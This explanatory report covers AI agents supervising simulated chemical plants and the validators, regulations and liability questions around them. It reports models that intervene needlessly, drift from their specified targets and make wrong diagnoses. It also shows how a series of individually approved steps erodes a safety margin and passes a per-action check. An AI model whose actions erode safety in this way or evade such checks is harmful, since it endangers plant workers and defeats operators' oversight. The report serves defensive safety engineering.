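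Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise, which makes 39 episodes for each configuration. In 15 episodes, a disturbance was too severe for basic control. In another 15, basic control could cope and the right response was to do nothing. The remaining 9 required a change of product grade that basic control could not follow. The table shows how many episodes stayed within all the hard limits on pressure, temperature and vessel levels:

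| What supervised the plant | Within limits | Trips | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 of 39 | 15 | None |
| Basic control with both advanced controls on | 39 of 39 | 0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | $0.07 |

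Across the four model configurations, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve for a reactant imbalance. At high effort, it diagnosed the same upset correctly and the plant kept running, but one pair of runs cannot show how much effort matters in general. In another, GLM-5.2 made the right diagnosis, then switched to a wrong one and acted on it. In the third, GLM-5.2 intervened when it should have done nothing.

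Needless intervention was common. Of the 60 episodes in which the right response was to do nothing, 42 (70%) included at least one action. Only one of those 42 ended in a trip, so the plant usually kept running despite the interference. But operators would hardly accept a colleague who intervened that often without need.

A simple rule table kept the plant within limits as well as the reasoning model did. The table followed ordinary alarm practice. It cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the advanced controls when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint in response to a level alarm. Handling the upsets on this benchmark therefore did not require reasoning, because the remedy was already on the list of actions and was switched off in the basic configuration.

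The language model's advantage was in diagnosis. It named the true cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in 2. This matters even if the plant stays within limits either way, because a crew has to find the cause to repair it. But the score is generous, because the model chose from a list of twelve diagnoses, could run up to twelve times in an episode, and was counted as correct if any of its answers in that episode was right. Its final answers were less accurate.

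Alhazmi also tested how much the validator contributed by running Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort again, first without the simulation check and then with no validator at all. Both times the plant stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. This is because, in the original run, the simulation check had rejected nothing and the fixed limits had rejected three proposals that were at or just over a limit.

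That test provides little evidence about weaker configurations. The fixed limits rejected 10 proposals from Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2, and Alhazmi did not run any of these configurations without the validator. The test also kept the action list and the simulator that the model could use to try out its ideas. Even 39 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

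Alhazmi also acknowledges that the experiment used one simulated process, made no comparison with human operators, and included no scenario without a prepared remedy. The model ran the reactant feed about 19% lower than the engineers' own advanced controls did, so some of its safety margin came from lower production. The scoring also treats an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip. No model ordered a shutdown, but because the benchmark penalises cautious ones, it is a poor guide to whether a model would shut a plant down when it should.

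### Twenty faults and five ways of checking

OperAItor compares validators more directly. Its simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Half of its 20 scenarios have one fault, and half have two or three at once. The faults include failed pumps, a leaking drum and a biased pressure sensor. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. Most stops were trips, but the count also includes any run in which the simulation broke down.

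The developers tested GPT-5 nano and three small open-weight models, which a plant could run on its own computers. In the main test, the agent made one decision when a fault appeared and another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. GPT-5 nano also ran under an earlier arrangement, in which it could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

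| Model | No validator | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In the main test, there were 18 stops without an agent. The first three models each had 7 stops without a validator and between 5 and 8 with one, so nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent. The developers estimate that the validated agents saved $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. They assumed that each stop cost $20,000, so the estimated savings mostly reflect the number of stops avoided.

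The number 7 recurs partly because seven scenarios were hard for everyone. Four involved a condenser that had lost most of its cooling, and three involved a leaking drum. For the four cooling failures, the developers tried each permitted action on its own and found none that would keep the plant within limits. They did not test combinations, which might have worked. A better validator cannot help if the list of permitted actions contains no good one, and the sensible response is then to call for help early.

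Fixed rules made the biggest difference to Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which went from 13 stops to 7. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking dangerous actions was therefore not the main reason for the improvement. The rules probably guided the model towards a usable command by requiring it to fill in a structured record and by returning specific reasons for a rejection. The developers acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the checks themselves.

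Using a language model to judge proposed actions raised Llama's stops from 13 to 15, and GPT-5 nano's from 9 to 11 when GPT-5 nano could decide every five minutes. In the main test, GPT-5 nano did slightly better with the judge, with 6 stops instead of 7. Each model judged its own proposals, so it was likely to repeat the same misunderstanding. The judge approved some actions that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped.

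Differences of one or two stops may be due to chance, because each combination ran only once per scenario. The group that built OperAItor also helped write the fixed rules. In a separate test, those rules blocked only 12 of 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals, including every attempt to bypass a safety function.

The simulated plant also paused while the agents worked, so the test didn't show the effect of slow checking. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, the plant stops about 7 minutes later unless someone acts. The monitoring software needs about two minutes to confirm the fault, and Mistral 7B with the simulation check then took 405 seconds (almost 7 minutes) per decision on average, so its answer would often have come too late on a real plant. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds.

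### How much the validator matters

The two experiments had different results because a validator can only help when the model proposes something bad. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort rarely did, while Llama 3.2 3B needed help in many scenarios. The validator helped GPT-5 nano most when the model could act every five minutes, which gave it more chances to make things worse. In the scenario with a leaking drum, for example, the agent without a validator lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after 23 minutes, compared with 46 when nobody did anything.

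A third experiment shows that a good model is not enough either. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had kept the plant within limits in all of Alhazmi's episodes. Every five minutes, the model set purity targets for the two ends of a simulated distillation column. In one set of conditions, when the feed rose by 20%, the model stopped aiming for the specified purity in 6 of 10 runs. It treated the disturbed purity as the new target and kept changing that target as the column drifted further from the specification.

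Rosenthal then added a validator that simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and tested it against nine limits. In those conditions, the accumulated error in the worst runs fell from about 11.5 to 0.8, and the typical error fell from 6.4 to 0.5. In a separate test without the validator, Rosenthal added one sentence to the model's instructions to remove the ambiguity about the target. None of the ten runs then drifted, and the typical error fell to 0.13.

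Clear instructions therefore worked better than the validator on this fault. But Rosenthal could write the extra sentence only after discovering the fault, whereas the validator limited the damage even though nobody had foreseen the fault. A plant needs both, because nobody can list every misunderstanding in advance.

Validators also cause problems when they reject good actions. In Rosenthal's column, the target purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot broke the rule. Such overshoots caused 534 of the validator's 590 rejections. In one set of operating conditions, the validator rejected the correct target at the first step of all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no previously accepted target to use instead. Setting the target slightly below the limit would probably have prevented most of these rejections, since the overshoots were less than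 a tenth of a percentage point.

The fallback when a validator rejects every proposal also matters. Most of OperAItor's validators then apply no new action, but the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios when nobody acted, so doing nothing was usually the wrong choice. The simulation check had a better fallback, because it could apply the best of the imperfect proposals if the simulation predicted a better result than doing nothing would give.

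Repeatedly rejecting a model's answers does not always lead it to a better one. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on a simulated reactor whose cooling valve had stuck almost closed. Feedback corrected small mistakes but not a basic misunderstanding of the fault. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four, and none of its runs that needed a correction recovered.

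A validator checks only the actions a model proposes, so it can't catch a failure to act. In Alhazmi's first version, the model's input listed each product target beside its measurement but did not state the gap between them. In one scenario, the model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. When Alhazmi added the gap to the input, the model corrected the grade every time. To prevent omissions, engineers have to improve the model's input or use an ordinary alarm that goes off when a problem persists and nobody has responded.

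### Safe steps that add up to harm

All the validators described so far judge one proposal at a time, so they can accept each action in a harmful series. In Alhazmi's experiment, for example, GLM-5.2 intervened unnecessarily when the reactor pressure was normal and no limit was close. It diagnosed several faults at once, switched on advanced controls, cut production and moved setpoints. The validator accepted each change, including the ones it simulated six hours ahead, but together they upset the vessel levels until the stripper drained and the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

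The column in Rosenthal drifted in the same way. The first few targets were only slightly off, and each was well within all nine limits. By the time the validator began to reject proposals, the last accepted target was already wrong, and the validator kept applying it. This stopped the drift but did not return the column to its specification. In a few cases, the validator even blocked the model's own attempt to go back.

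One of OperAItor's rules shows how such a series gets through. The rule uses a safety margin that equals 1 in normal running and 0 at a protective limit. It rejects an action if the simulation predicts that the plant will cross a limit within 30 minutes, or that the lowest margin will fall more than 0.2 below its level if nothing changes. Suppose that each action costs 0.15:

| Accepted actions | Margin | Change compared with doing nothing |
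|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | None |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.15, accepted |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.15, accepted |
| 3 | 0.55 | −0.15, accepted |
| 6 | 0.10 | −0.15, accepted |

A check that would reject a single action cutting the margin from 1 to 0.10 can accept six smaller actions that add up to the same cut, because each one is assessed from the state the previous one left. The plant has not crossed a limit, but a small disturbance could now trip it.

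Limits on how often the model may act, such as the waiting times and action budget in Alhazmi's validator, slow a harmful series of actions but don't check its combined effect. A better rule would also compare each proposal with the state of the plant before the first action. If the total loss could not exceed 0.3, the validator would reject the third action in the table. For Rosenthal's column, a rule could limit how far a target may move from the operator's specification, whatever the last accepted target was. However, some recoveries need several steps that temporarily reduce the margin, and a strict limit on total loss would block those too.

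Other fields have the same problem. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network. The agent can gradually reduce the share reserved for the emergency services, with every step passing its check, until the network misses its required recovery time. The paper argues that the central task is to check the whole course of action. Nobody has a general method for this yet. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists as an open research problem how to tell when guarantees about the parts of a system add up to a guarantee about the whole.

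### When the simulator is wrong too

A simulation check is only as reliable as its model of the plant. Suppose a reactor gives off 8.5 megawatts of heat, and its cooling system can remove 12 when clean. Deposits in the cooler have reduced this to 9, but the simulator still uses the original figure. The AI proposes raising production by 10%, which increases the heat to 9.35 megawatts. The simulator predicts a comfortable margin, so the validator accepts the change, and the real reactor's temperature starts to climb because the cooler can't remove all the heat.

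Checking an AI's proposed action on a simulator is riskier if the AI used the same simulator to choose that action. Alhazmi's model could test actions on a simulator before proposing one, and the validator then used that simulator to decide whether to veto the proposal. This may be why the validator never rejected a proposal from Claude Sonnet 5, which had probably already dropped the actions that the simulator predicted would trip the plant. If the simulator is wrong, the model can propose a harmful action and the validator can approve it because of the same error.

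The simulator also started from the measurements and had no direct information about the disturbance. Alhazmi reports that it sometimes predicted an action was safe when the action later contributed to a trip, and expects the same to happen on a real plant.

OperAItor avoids this problem by giving the validator an exact copy of the simulated plant, including any active faults. No real plant has such a copy, so simulation checks would probably work less well there. Even with this advantage, the three more capable models stopped at least as often in the main test with simulation alone as they did without a validator. A perfect forecast of the next 30 minutes does not help if the model has not proposed a good action, or if the harm comes later.

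A simulator can test an action only against faults that someone has already modelled, as *From Detection to Action* acknowledges. Simulation checks are therefore weakest when a fault occurs for the first time, which is also when a prepared rule is least likely to cover it.

Fixed rules can catch some of a simulator's errors because they rely on different information. The fouled cooler's valve would already be about 94% open to remove 8.5 of the available 9 megawatts. A rule that forbids raising production when the cooling valve is more than 90% open would reject the proposal even if no one had noticed the deposits. In OperAItor, adding simulation to the fixed rules did not reduce stops for three of the four models. But that plant's simulator was perfect, so the experiment could not show how the two checks might correct each other's errors.

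Engineers can also keep checking an action after the validator has accepted it. Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted course with the actual one whenever an action takes time to unfold, such as a slow setpoint change. If the two diverge, the control system could stop the change, refuse further proposals based on that simulator and alert the operator while there is still some margin left.

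## How is an AI monitoring system shown to be safe, and kept so?

Validators and limits on actions reduce the harm an AI model can do, but the plant's owner still has to show that the whole system is safe enough to run, with evidence that stays valid as the plant changes. Engineers have an established method for doing this with conventional safety systems, but it is poorly suited to AI.

### Certifying a conventional safety function

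IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry. Both standards centre on the safety function, a single defined protective action, such as closing a feed valve within five seconds when the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals. Engineers work out how far the function has to reduce the risk, and this sets its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, each level is a band of failure probability:

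| Level | The function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

For hardware, engineers use failure rates to calculate the probability that a device will not work when needed. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks about once in 50 years, a rate λ of 0.02 a year, and the fault can be found only by a test done every T = 1 year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is stuck when needed is about λT/2 = 0.01. Testing twice a year halves that chance.

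Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the day it is written, so no such rate predicts them. The standards therefore regulate its development. Developers specify every behaviour the function needs, trace each test back to a requirement, and use stricter methods at higher levels.

### Why a learned model fits badly

Engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks that nobody can fully specify, such as warning an operator when a plant is heading for trouble, so developers supply examples instead of rules. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety consultancy Adelard concluded that the lack of a full specification and the opaque way models reach decisions make hazard analysis very difficult. They also limit what testing can achieve.

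Plants install a second transmitter of the same type because two seldom break in the same hour. A second copy of a model doesn't add this protection, since both copies make the same mistake when they receive the same readings. A model's failure rate depends on how often the plant enters conditions that the training data did not cover, and nobody knows that in advance. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

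Testing can establish a model's failure rate only if future upsets resemble the tested ones. Even then, showing with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1 time in 100 takes 299 upsets in a row without a failure. A plant with 30 upsets a year would need about ten years to reach that number. Simulated upsets can be run sooner, but they leave out faults that nobody has modelled.

A programmer who corrects one rule can usually show which other rules the correction affects, but retraining can change a model's response to any input, so developers have to gather the evidence of its safety again. Software that keeps learning while it runs is even harder to assess, because its developers would have to show that every possible change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

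### Keeping AI outside the safety function

A technical report usually known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A model decides when to trip the reactor |
| In equipment that a conventional safety function guards | A model moves setpoints, and a fixed interlock trips the reactor at the pressure limit |
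| In designing a safety function | A model drafts the hazard study or writes the interlock's code |

TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Those are to come in TS 22440, a series of technical specifications with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The series was still in draft in spring 2026, and ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of the examples part on 11 April. Assessors therefore had no finished international requirements for AI to check a system against.

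Most advice favours using a conventional safety function to guard against the AI's errors. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, with conventional systems limiting what the AI can output. If every output those systems allow is safe, the owner does not need to know how often the model is wrong.

However, an AI system outside the safety function can raise the risk by making the plant need that function more often. The three regulators give the example of software that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and so does the reactor. If a plant needs its shutdown system three times as often, accidents become three times as frequent, even though the shutdown system has not changed.

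Advice to operators is harder to classify. An assistant that only displays text becomes part of a safeguard if the owner's risk calculation counts an operator who relies on its advice as protection, even though the assistant appears to be outside every safety function. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates advisory systems low for autonomy, but warns that they can pose a high risk if they mislead operators about critical decisions. It also rates risk higher when an error is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

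### What regulators and agencies ask for

Little of the official advice is binding. The three nuclear regulators describe their paper as neither requirements nor guidance, and CISA and its partner agencies describe all the actions in theirs as voluntary. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, takes a firmer position in *Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*, a letter to the companies it supervises. Its regulations do not depend on the technology, so they already apply to AI. Among other things, Havtil expects that:

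- AI that forms part of a barrier meets the same demands for reliability, integrity and independence as any other component.
- The company documents the training data and tests, and inspectors can see the documents.
- Tests cover failures and accidents as well as normal running.
- The screen shows the limits and uncertainty of the AI's results.
- A maintenance programme finds and corrects faults and biases in the model.
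- Staff who use the AI train and hold drills with it, and users and employees' representatives contribute to its development and introduction.

The demand for equal reliability is very hard to meet in light of the nuclear regulators' statement. If a barrier needs a calculated failure probability and nobody can calculate one for an AI model, the model cannot yet qualify as a barrier on its own. Havtil does not draw this conclusion, but it considers the knowledge so limited that companies should apply the precautionary principle.

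CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They expect plants to use predictive models near the process and language models mostly in business networks, but products such as Honeywell's assistant already bring language models into the control room. These assistants do not make safety decisions, but an operator may make one based on what they display.

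The agencies' practical recommendations would suit most monitoring systems. Owners should try the AI on test equipment first, then on realistic equipment that is not running the plant, and only then in production. They should set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and write procedures for bypassing the AI when it fails. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The agencies also want owners to know how many false alarms to expect for each real one.

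### Making the case for one system

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place and that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. A safety case does not need a single failure probability for the model, so it suits AI better than an integrity level alone. In trials with industry, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why AI for inspecting welds and sorting nuclear waste would be incompatible with this approach, though the report is not a formal regulatory position.

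The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran a similar exercise on AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. Participants wrote a mock safety case and examined it over two workshops. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* reports that they concluded an AI's explanations alone are not enough where the safety consequences are serious. They also wanted representative, well-governed data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that they suggested strictly limiting the AI to the conditions it was trained on and checking it with fixed rules or physical models.

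For an assistant that forecasts alarms in a refinery, the case might consist of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant cannot change the process | A test confirms that its computer cannot send commands to the control system |
| Ordinary alarms work without it | Engineers switch it off and confirm that every alarm still appears on time |
| It recognises unfamiliar conditions | It flags recordings from outside its training range |
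| Operators handle upsets at least as well with it, including when it is wrong | Drills with right, wrong and missing forecasts |
| The other claims stay true after changes | Records of reviews and repeated tests |

Engineers could establish the top two claims in a few days. The claim about operators is much harder to establish, and an owner may be tempted to skip the drills. A good assessor would not accept a statement that a trained person always makes the final decision as a substitute, because people in other fields often follow wrong advice.

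### A new catalyst makes normal running look like a fault

Suppose a monitor like the one for the two thermometers watches a reactor in which a catalyst speeds up a reaction that gives off heat. It tracks the feed temperature and the temperature rise across the catalyst. Hotter feed reacts faster, so the two have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data. The limits are again 0.33 for SPE, which measures how far a reading departs from the learned pattern, and 6.6 for T², which measures how far the plant has moved along that pattern.

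During a planned shutdown, a crew replaces the catalyst with a fresh charge of the same type. Fresh catalyst is more active, so a cooler feed now gives the usual temperature rise. The feed temperature settles two standard deviations below its old average while the rise stays at its average, a reading of (−2, 0).

1. The score is 0.707 × (−2) = −1.41, so the rebuilt reading is (−1, −1).
2. SPE is (−1)² + 1² = 2, six times its limit.
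3. T² is (−1.41)²/1.95 = 1.0, well below its limit.

A monitor might raise an alarm that never clears even though the reactor is working normally. If a language model's prompt still contains the old feed temperature, the model might attribute the alarm to a failing heater.

Somebody may then raise the SPE limit to 4, which stops the alarm. If an impurity in the feed then starts to poison the fresh catalyst, the reaction slows and the temperature rise shrinks, so the reading moves from (−2, 0) towards (−2, −2). That matches the old pattern, so SPE falls to 0, lower than it was during healthy running. T² would exceed its limit only when the temperature rise had fallen by about three standard deviations. A model retrained on the fresh catalyst, with the same spread in its readings, would react after a fall of about 0.8 standard deviations.

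Retraining is the proper remedy, but on the first day with fresh catalyst there are no readings to train on. Records from the last time the catalyst was fresh may help. Otherwise, operators have to rely on ordinary alarms for some weeks while engineers collect data. The engineers also have to check that the reactor is running normally during that period, because the model would learn any fault as normal. Automatic retraining poses a similar danger when a sensor drifts slowly, since each new version is trained to treat a little more of the error as normal.

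Plants already have a procedure for reviewing alterations, called management of change. US process-safety rules require one for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, but exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. A fresh charge of the same catalyst would probably be exempt, so the people who maintain the model might not be told about it, even though it changes the plant behavior that the model monitors.

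An owner can close this gap by listing the events that require a check of the AI, whether or not they count as changes to the plant:

| Event | What it can affect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh catalyst or different raw material | The learned picture of normal running | Retrain, then replay past upsets |
| Recalibrated or replaced sensor | The model's inputs, which may jump | Compare readings before and after |
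| Vendor's update to the language model | Diagnoses and advice | Replay past upsets case by case |
| Edited prompt or plant description | The causes that the model considers | Replay past upsets case by case |
| Changed alarm limit | The smallest fault that the monitor detects | Calculate that fault and have a second engineer approve it |

An updated AI can be more accurate on average and still make errors the old version did not, so comparing averages is not enough. If the old version diagnosed 90 of 100 stored upsets correctly and the new one diagnoses 92, the update may have corrected 7 errors and introduced 5. Operators may have learned to trust the AI on those 5 upsets.

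ONR notes that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends a proportionate assessment of what each change affects. It also considers it prudent to start with stricter controls when the AI's reliability is uncertain, and relax them as operating evidence accumulates. A new model version could go through the same stages, running in the background beside the old one before operators see its advice.

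### When engineers rely on AI to find the hazards

All of these safeguards depend on an earlier study of what can go wrong. If the study misses a hazard, nobody designs a safety function for it, and tests of the existing functions will not reveal the gap. The usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators works through the piping diagram section by section, asking what would happen if there were no flow, reverse flow or higher pressure, for example. For each deviation, they record the causes, consequences and safeguards. This takes a lot of time, so automating it is attractive.

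Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four language models the same piping diagram and a standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert version, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore look much like an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, which depend on people carrying them out. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, so newer ones probably do better.

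Experts who review an AI-drafted hazard analysis can remove invalid scenarios but may not add the missing ones. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI draft narrows what analysts look for. The draft defines what counts as a relevant failure, and checking its entries leaves less time to search for others. Analysts also doubt hazards that the AI did not list, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes.

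Siddique's mathematical model multiplies these effects. It assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. For the hazards that the AI missed, the reviewer's ability shrinks to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%. The pair then finds 65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%, which is 68%. The model gives these results for different ways of working:

| Way of working | Hazards found |
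|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer lists hazards first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these numbers rather than measuring them, so they illustrate an argument about order but are not evidence of its effect. The comparison is also uneven because it cuts the reviewer's time by 40% but gives the engineer who goes first the full schedule. Applying the same cut to both would give about 67% for the engineer who goes first, no better than reviewing a draft. So in this model, working first helps only if managers do not cut the time for it.

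The result also depends on how many of the hazards the AI finds by itself. By Siddique's formula, reviewing a draft matches one engineer working alone once the AI finds about 84% of them. The paper gives 74%, which does not follow from that formula. Future models may well exceed either figure on common equipment, but this will be harder to show on an unusual plant, where nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare with.

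AI also catches omissions, which is the best reply to Siddique's warning and the basis for the last row of the table. People who have worked on a plant for years stop noticing some of its hazards, and a tired team may skip a deviation late in the day. A high error rate matters much less when the AI looks for gaps than when it writes the draft. If it suggests 34 extra scenarios and the team needs two minutes to judge each, the review takes just over an hour, which a single valid addition could justify.

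HAZOP teams can get this benefit by finishing their own list before they see the AI's. They should keep a dated copy of their list, because an independent assessor cannot tell from the final worksheet which list came first.

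## Who is responsible when an AI recommendation contributes to an accident?

If a hazard study misses a fault and an AI assistant then misdiagnoses it, several people and companies may have helped to cause the accident that follows. An invented case helps show what each of them could have done. A batch reactor has two thermometers. All the ingredients go in at the start, and cooling water removes the heat from their reaction.

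1. Thermometer 2 sticks at its usual value. An hour later the cooling weakens and the reactor heats up, so only thermometer 1 rises.
2. The assistant names a failed thermometer 1 as the cause. It advises the operator to continue the batch and have the thermometer replaced.
3. The operator accepts the advice and sends a technician to the reactor.
4. Eight minutes later the pressure reaches its limit, and the safety instrumented system starts emergency cooling. By then the reaction is producing heat faster than the cooling can remove it.
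5. Solids have partly blocked the relief valve, so the gas cannot escape fast enough. The vessel ruptures and injures the technician.

Emergency cooling at step 2 would have ruined the batch and saved the vessel.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The thermometers disagreed, and the screen showed only one possible cause | Started emergency cooling, or looked at the pressure trend first |
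| Shift manager | The shift was one person short, and operators rarely questioned the assistant | Put a second person at the panel |
| Plant owner | Thermometer 2 had stuck twice that year, solids had blocked the relief valve before, and no drill had included wrong advice | Fitted a third thermometer, cleaned the valve, run the drills |
| Integrator (the firm that connected the model to the plant) | The software could not distinguish a failed thermometer from a hot reactor | Displayed both causes and the quickest way to tell them apart |
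| Model supplier | The model sometimes gives a confident diagnosis on thin evidence, but not that anyone used it beside a reactor | Documented the weakness and asked customers about such uses |

Any of the five parties could have made the rupture less likely. The operator had eight minutes to act and was relying on a misleading screen, while the owner had months and knew about both faulty devices.

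### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for harm only if they caused or contributed to it and understood the situation well enough to prevent it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies these two conditions to people who oversee AI. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave a "responsibility gap" when they cause harm and neither their makers nor their users could have predicted what they would do, because nobody then meets both conditions.

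The reactor case has no such gap. The integrator knew about the ambiguous reading and built the screen that hid it, and the owner knew about the thermometer and the valve. Suppose instead that thermometer 2 had never stuck, the relief valve was clean but too small for a reaction no chemist had expected, and the integrator's screen had shown both causes in every test. Then one day the model omitted one of them, for reasons nobody could reconstruct. There would then be a gap, because everyone had worked carefully and the technician was still injured.

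People can also be to blame for not knowing something. An owner who never tested the assistant with a stuck thermometer cannot excuse an accident by saying that the assistant's answer was a surprise. This narrows the responsibility gap considerably, because testing would have revealed much of the behavior that seems unpredictable. Some of the gap remains, since nobody can test every combination of faults.

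Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued in her 2019 article on "moral crumple zones" that people may blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that this person barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed.

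The reactor's operator could easily end up in this position. The log would contain a clear, accurate line such as "14:06, recommendation accepted". Retraining or dismissing one person would also cost the owner much less than fitting new instruments and withdrawing the assistant.

A responsibility gap therefore tends to make a crumple zone more likely, because investigators who find no one else clearly at fault can still attribute the accident to the operator's click.

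Operators can still be to blame. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, ABB researchers Tan and Hoffmann (2026) describe an operator who asks an assistant how to run the process in an unsafe condition that looks more profitable. That operator would know the risk and cause any resulting harm. An investigator would still want to know whether a manager had demanded the extra profit.

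### The owner's duty, tested at Buncefield

Many safety professionals would object that plants have no responsibility gap, because the law already makes the company answer for any equipment it chooses to use. HSE Review's *AI and accountability at Intersec 2026* (2026) quotes Waddah Ghanem making this point at an industry panel: "We delegate responsibility, but we do not delegate accountability."

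The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, is a good test case because staff were relying on automatic level measurement when it failed. The accident involved no AI. The official investigation found that a gauge had stuck and a switch did not work, although Wen and colleagues cite Buncefield as a possible result of excessive dependence on "AI-based automated technologies".

The COMAH Competent Authority, two British regulators acting jointly, published the findings in *Buncefield*. On the night of 10 December a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stopped registering the rising level, so the three alarms that depended on it could not go off. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline, but the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position was missing. Petrol began to overflow at about 05:37. By the time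 the vapour exploded, just after 06:01, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

The control-room supervisors, who did an operator's job, would have been easy to blame. They habitually let tanks fill until an alarm went off, and they resisted hiring another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay. A couple of minutes before the explosion, the supervisor on duty tried to divert the delivery but shut off the wrong pipeline.

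But the investigators also looked at why the supervisors worked like this. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the operations manager did not know how often. Supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time on their single screen. Another company controlled the flow in the pipeline and had raised it from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without telling the supervisors. Some supervisors worked 84 hours in a week.

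The prosecutors charged five companies and no individuals. All five pleaded guilty or were convicted in 2010:

| Company | Role | Offence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Employed the staff and ran the site | Failing to protect employees and others; water pollution | £3.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Joint venture of Total and Chevron, legally responsible for the site | Failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident; water pollution | £1.45 million |
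| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring site, where a containment wall leaked | The same two offences | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems 2003 | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | Failing to protect people it did not employ | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | The same offence as Motherwell | £1,000 |

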